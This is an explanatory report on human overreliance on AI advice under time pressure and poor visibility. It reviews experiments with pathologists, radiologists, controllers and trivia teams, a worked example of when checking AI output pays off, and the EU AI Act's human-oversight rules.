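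### Professionals with AI advice

Few recent experiments have varied professionals' workload while they used AI advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) did so with 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. They worked alone first, then judged the images again two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Half of the images in each round had a time limit.

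The AI improved the experts' estimates overall and made up for some of the harm from time pressure. But in about 7 percent of cases, an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after receiving wrong advice. This happened no more often under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

The task allowed people to follow advice partway, which a choice between "target" and "no target" does not. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

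weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

For example, an expert who first estimates 30 percent, sees advice of 50 percent and settles on 40 percent has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate, and had more influence when time was short. Time pressure can therefore make wrong advice more harmful without misleading more people. More experienced experts depended less on the AI's estimate.

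Experts who judge an image twice, two weeks apart, sometimes change their answer without any advice, so the AI may not have caused all of the 7 percent. The experiment had only 28 people, so it could also have missed a modest increase under time pressure.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists seemed much more vulnerable to wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

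The two studies measured different things, so these figures don't show that radiologists are more easily misled than pathologists. Dratsch and colleagues compared results after wrong advice with results after right advice, so part of the gap comes from right suggestions helping people. Rosbach and colleagues counted only correct answers that people later gave up. The mammography experiment shows that experienced professionals can follow a lot of wrong advice even without a second task or a degraded image. It did not test whether a heavier workload would make this worse.

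Live ultrasound would be a good place to test whether the findings carry over to today's AI advisers, because the sonographer has to move the probe, interpret a noisy picture and deal with the patient at the same time. But according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, no comparable experiment has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong AI advice during a live scan.

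*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* tested expert and student controllers on AI advice with and without a heatmap explaining it. Recordings of brain activity indicated a lower workload with the heatmap, and controllers were more willing to use the system. The experiment measured workload instead of varying it, so it too doesn't show how controllers would use the advice on a busy shift.

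*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes a military study design that combines time pressure with a poor view. People first classify aircraft as friendly or hostile in 10 or 7 seconds, with identifying features partly or fully hidden, and then receive a recommendation that may be wrong. However, answering before seeing the advice usually reduces overreliance.

### Missed help and misleading help

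*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people rejected good AI advice and how often bad advice misled them. In its trivia tournaments, 23 experienced players worked in teams with 16 AI systems. On bonus questions, a team first agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave its official answer.

Teams were right 43 percent of the time before seeing the AI answers and 82 percent afterwards. A randomly chosen AI teammate would have been right 59 percent of the time. Gor and colleagues defined the two kinds of failure as follows:

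- **Missed help:** the team was wrong and kept its answer, although the correct one appeared somewhere in the AI systems' answers or explanations. This happened on 3.9 percent of such occasions.
- **Misleading help:** the team was right, at least one AI system was wrong, and the team changed its answer. This happened on 1.7 percent of such occasions.

The published averages imply roughly 15 cases of missed help per 1,000 questions and at most 7 of misleading help. But the definition of missed help leaves out teams that switched from one wrong answer to another while ignoring a correct AI answer. When a team didn't know the answer and had to decide which AI to believe, it chose correctly 83 percent of the time.

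Teams also did badly in some situations despite the low averages. When one AI system agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, the team missed the correct answer 64.5 percent of the time. This could be a serious problem when an operator and an AI model share a poor view, because the same blur might lead both to the same mistake. The operator would then take the model's agreement as confirmation.

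The explanations did not always help teams judge the answers. The best signs of a correct AI answer were an explanation that showed an understanding of the question and coherent reasoning. But players' choices were more closely linked to surface features, such as whether the explanation included quotations. Judging coherence probably takes more effort than noticing a quotation, so a busy person might depend on surface features even more. Gor and colleagues did not vary the players' workload, so their results can't confirm this.

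Players got better at choosing between AI answers as the tournament went on. They were enthusiasts who could discuss each answer with teammates and soon found out whether they were right, so a lone operator would probably learn more slowly. The AI systems used older models such as GPT-4.1, and the questions were written so that people and AI would do well on different ones, so the exact percentages may not hold for current models.

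### What higher accuracy does

A more accurate AI gives wrong advice less often, but people should then follow a larger share of that wrong advice. In the earlier noon example, the software was right 84 percent of the time, and the ideal observer followed 43 percent of its wrong "target" verdicts. If the software were right 97 percent of the time, the ideal observer would follow 77 percent of them. But out of 1,000 shapes, the number of wrong verdicts followed would fall from about 69 to 23.

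Higher accuracy also makes checking less worthwhile. Suppose again that the operator loses 100 points for an error and 5 for a check in a quiet period, and that a check catches 80 percent of errors. With the 84 percent software, a check saves an average of 12.8 points, so the operator should check. With the 97 percent software, it saves only 2.4, so the operator should not. Now suppose that fog reduces the accuracy of either system to 69 percent and that checks catch only 40 percent of errors. If neither operator notices the change, the first will keep checking and the second will keep skipping checks.

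| Software in clear air | Operator's habit | Errors accepted per 1,000, clear air | Errors accepted per 1,000, fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% right | Checks everything | 32 | 186 |
| 97% right | Checks nothing | 30 | 310 |

In clear air, the better software lets through about as many errors as before but saves the operator 1,000 checks. In fog, the operator who has stopped checking accepts far more errors. When the effort of checking is counted along with the errors, the better software is still better overall unless more than about 41 percent of the work is in fog. That comparison would change if errors in fog did more harm, as they may for a pilot close to the ground.

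An operator with more accurate software also has fewer chances to learn from its errors. Someone who receives 20 pieces of advice a day would encounter about three errors a day at 84 percent accuracy, but about three in a five-day week at 97 percent. An operator who never checks the advice might not notice any of the errors.

The best policy in this example is to skip checks in clear air and resume them in fog, when each check is worth 12.4 points. The operator therefore needs to know when the software's accuracy has fallen. A visibility measurement or a working "cannot tell" option would be more useful for this than an average accuracy figure.

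### What European rules ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or override a system's output and stay aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on it, which the Act calls automation bias. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, at least two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. But if both people look at the same blurred photograph, they may make the same mistake.

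The Act as passed in 2024 applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Article 14 does not require providers to test whether busy people catch wrong advice. Other articles require them to test that a system performs consistently for its intended purpose, and to tell users about foreseeable circumstances that could reduce its accuracy. Fog could be one of those circumstances, but a provider could warn users about it without measuring how they respond to the system's errors in fog.

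The Act leaves out systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover a military drone's marking software. Article 14 also does not apply directly to AI in certified aircraft, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when making aviation rules for such AI.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance in 2024 on machine-learning systems that assist people or work with them as a team, and a formal proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025. Under the 2024 guidance, developers should define a system's operating conditions and verify that its model remains robust in adverse ones. The guidance also sets objectives for how people and the system should work together. It is not binding, so it does not by itself require any test. Checking that a model works in fog would also not show whether a pilot who is busy with other tasks and looking into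 the same fog would notice when the model fails.
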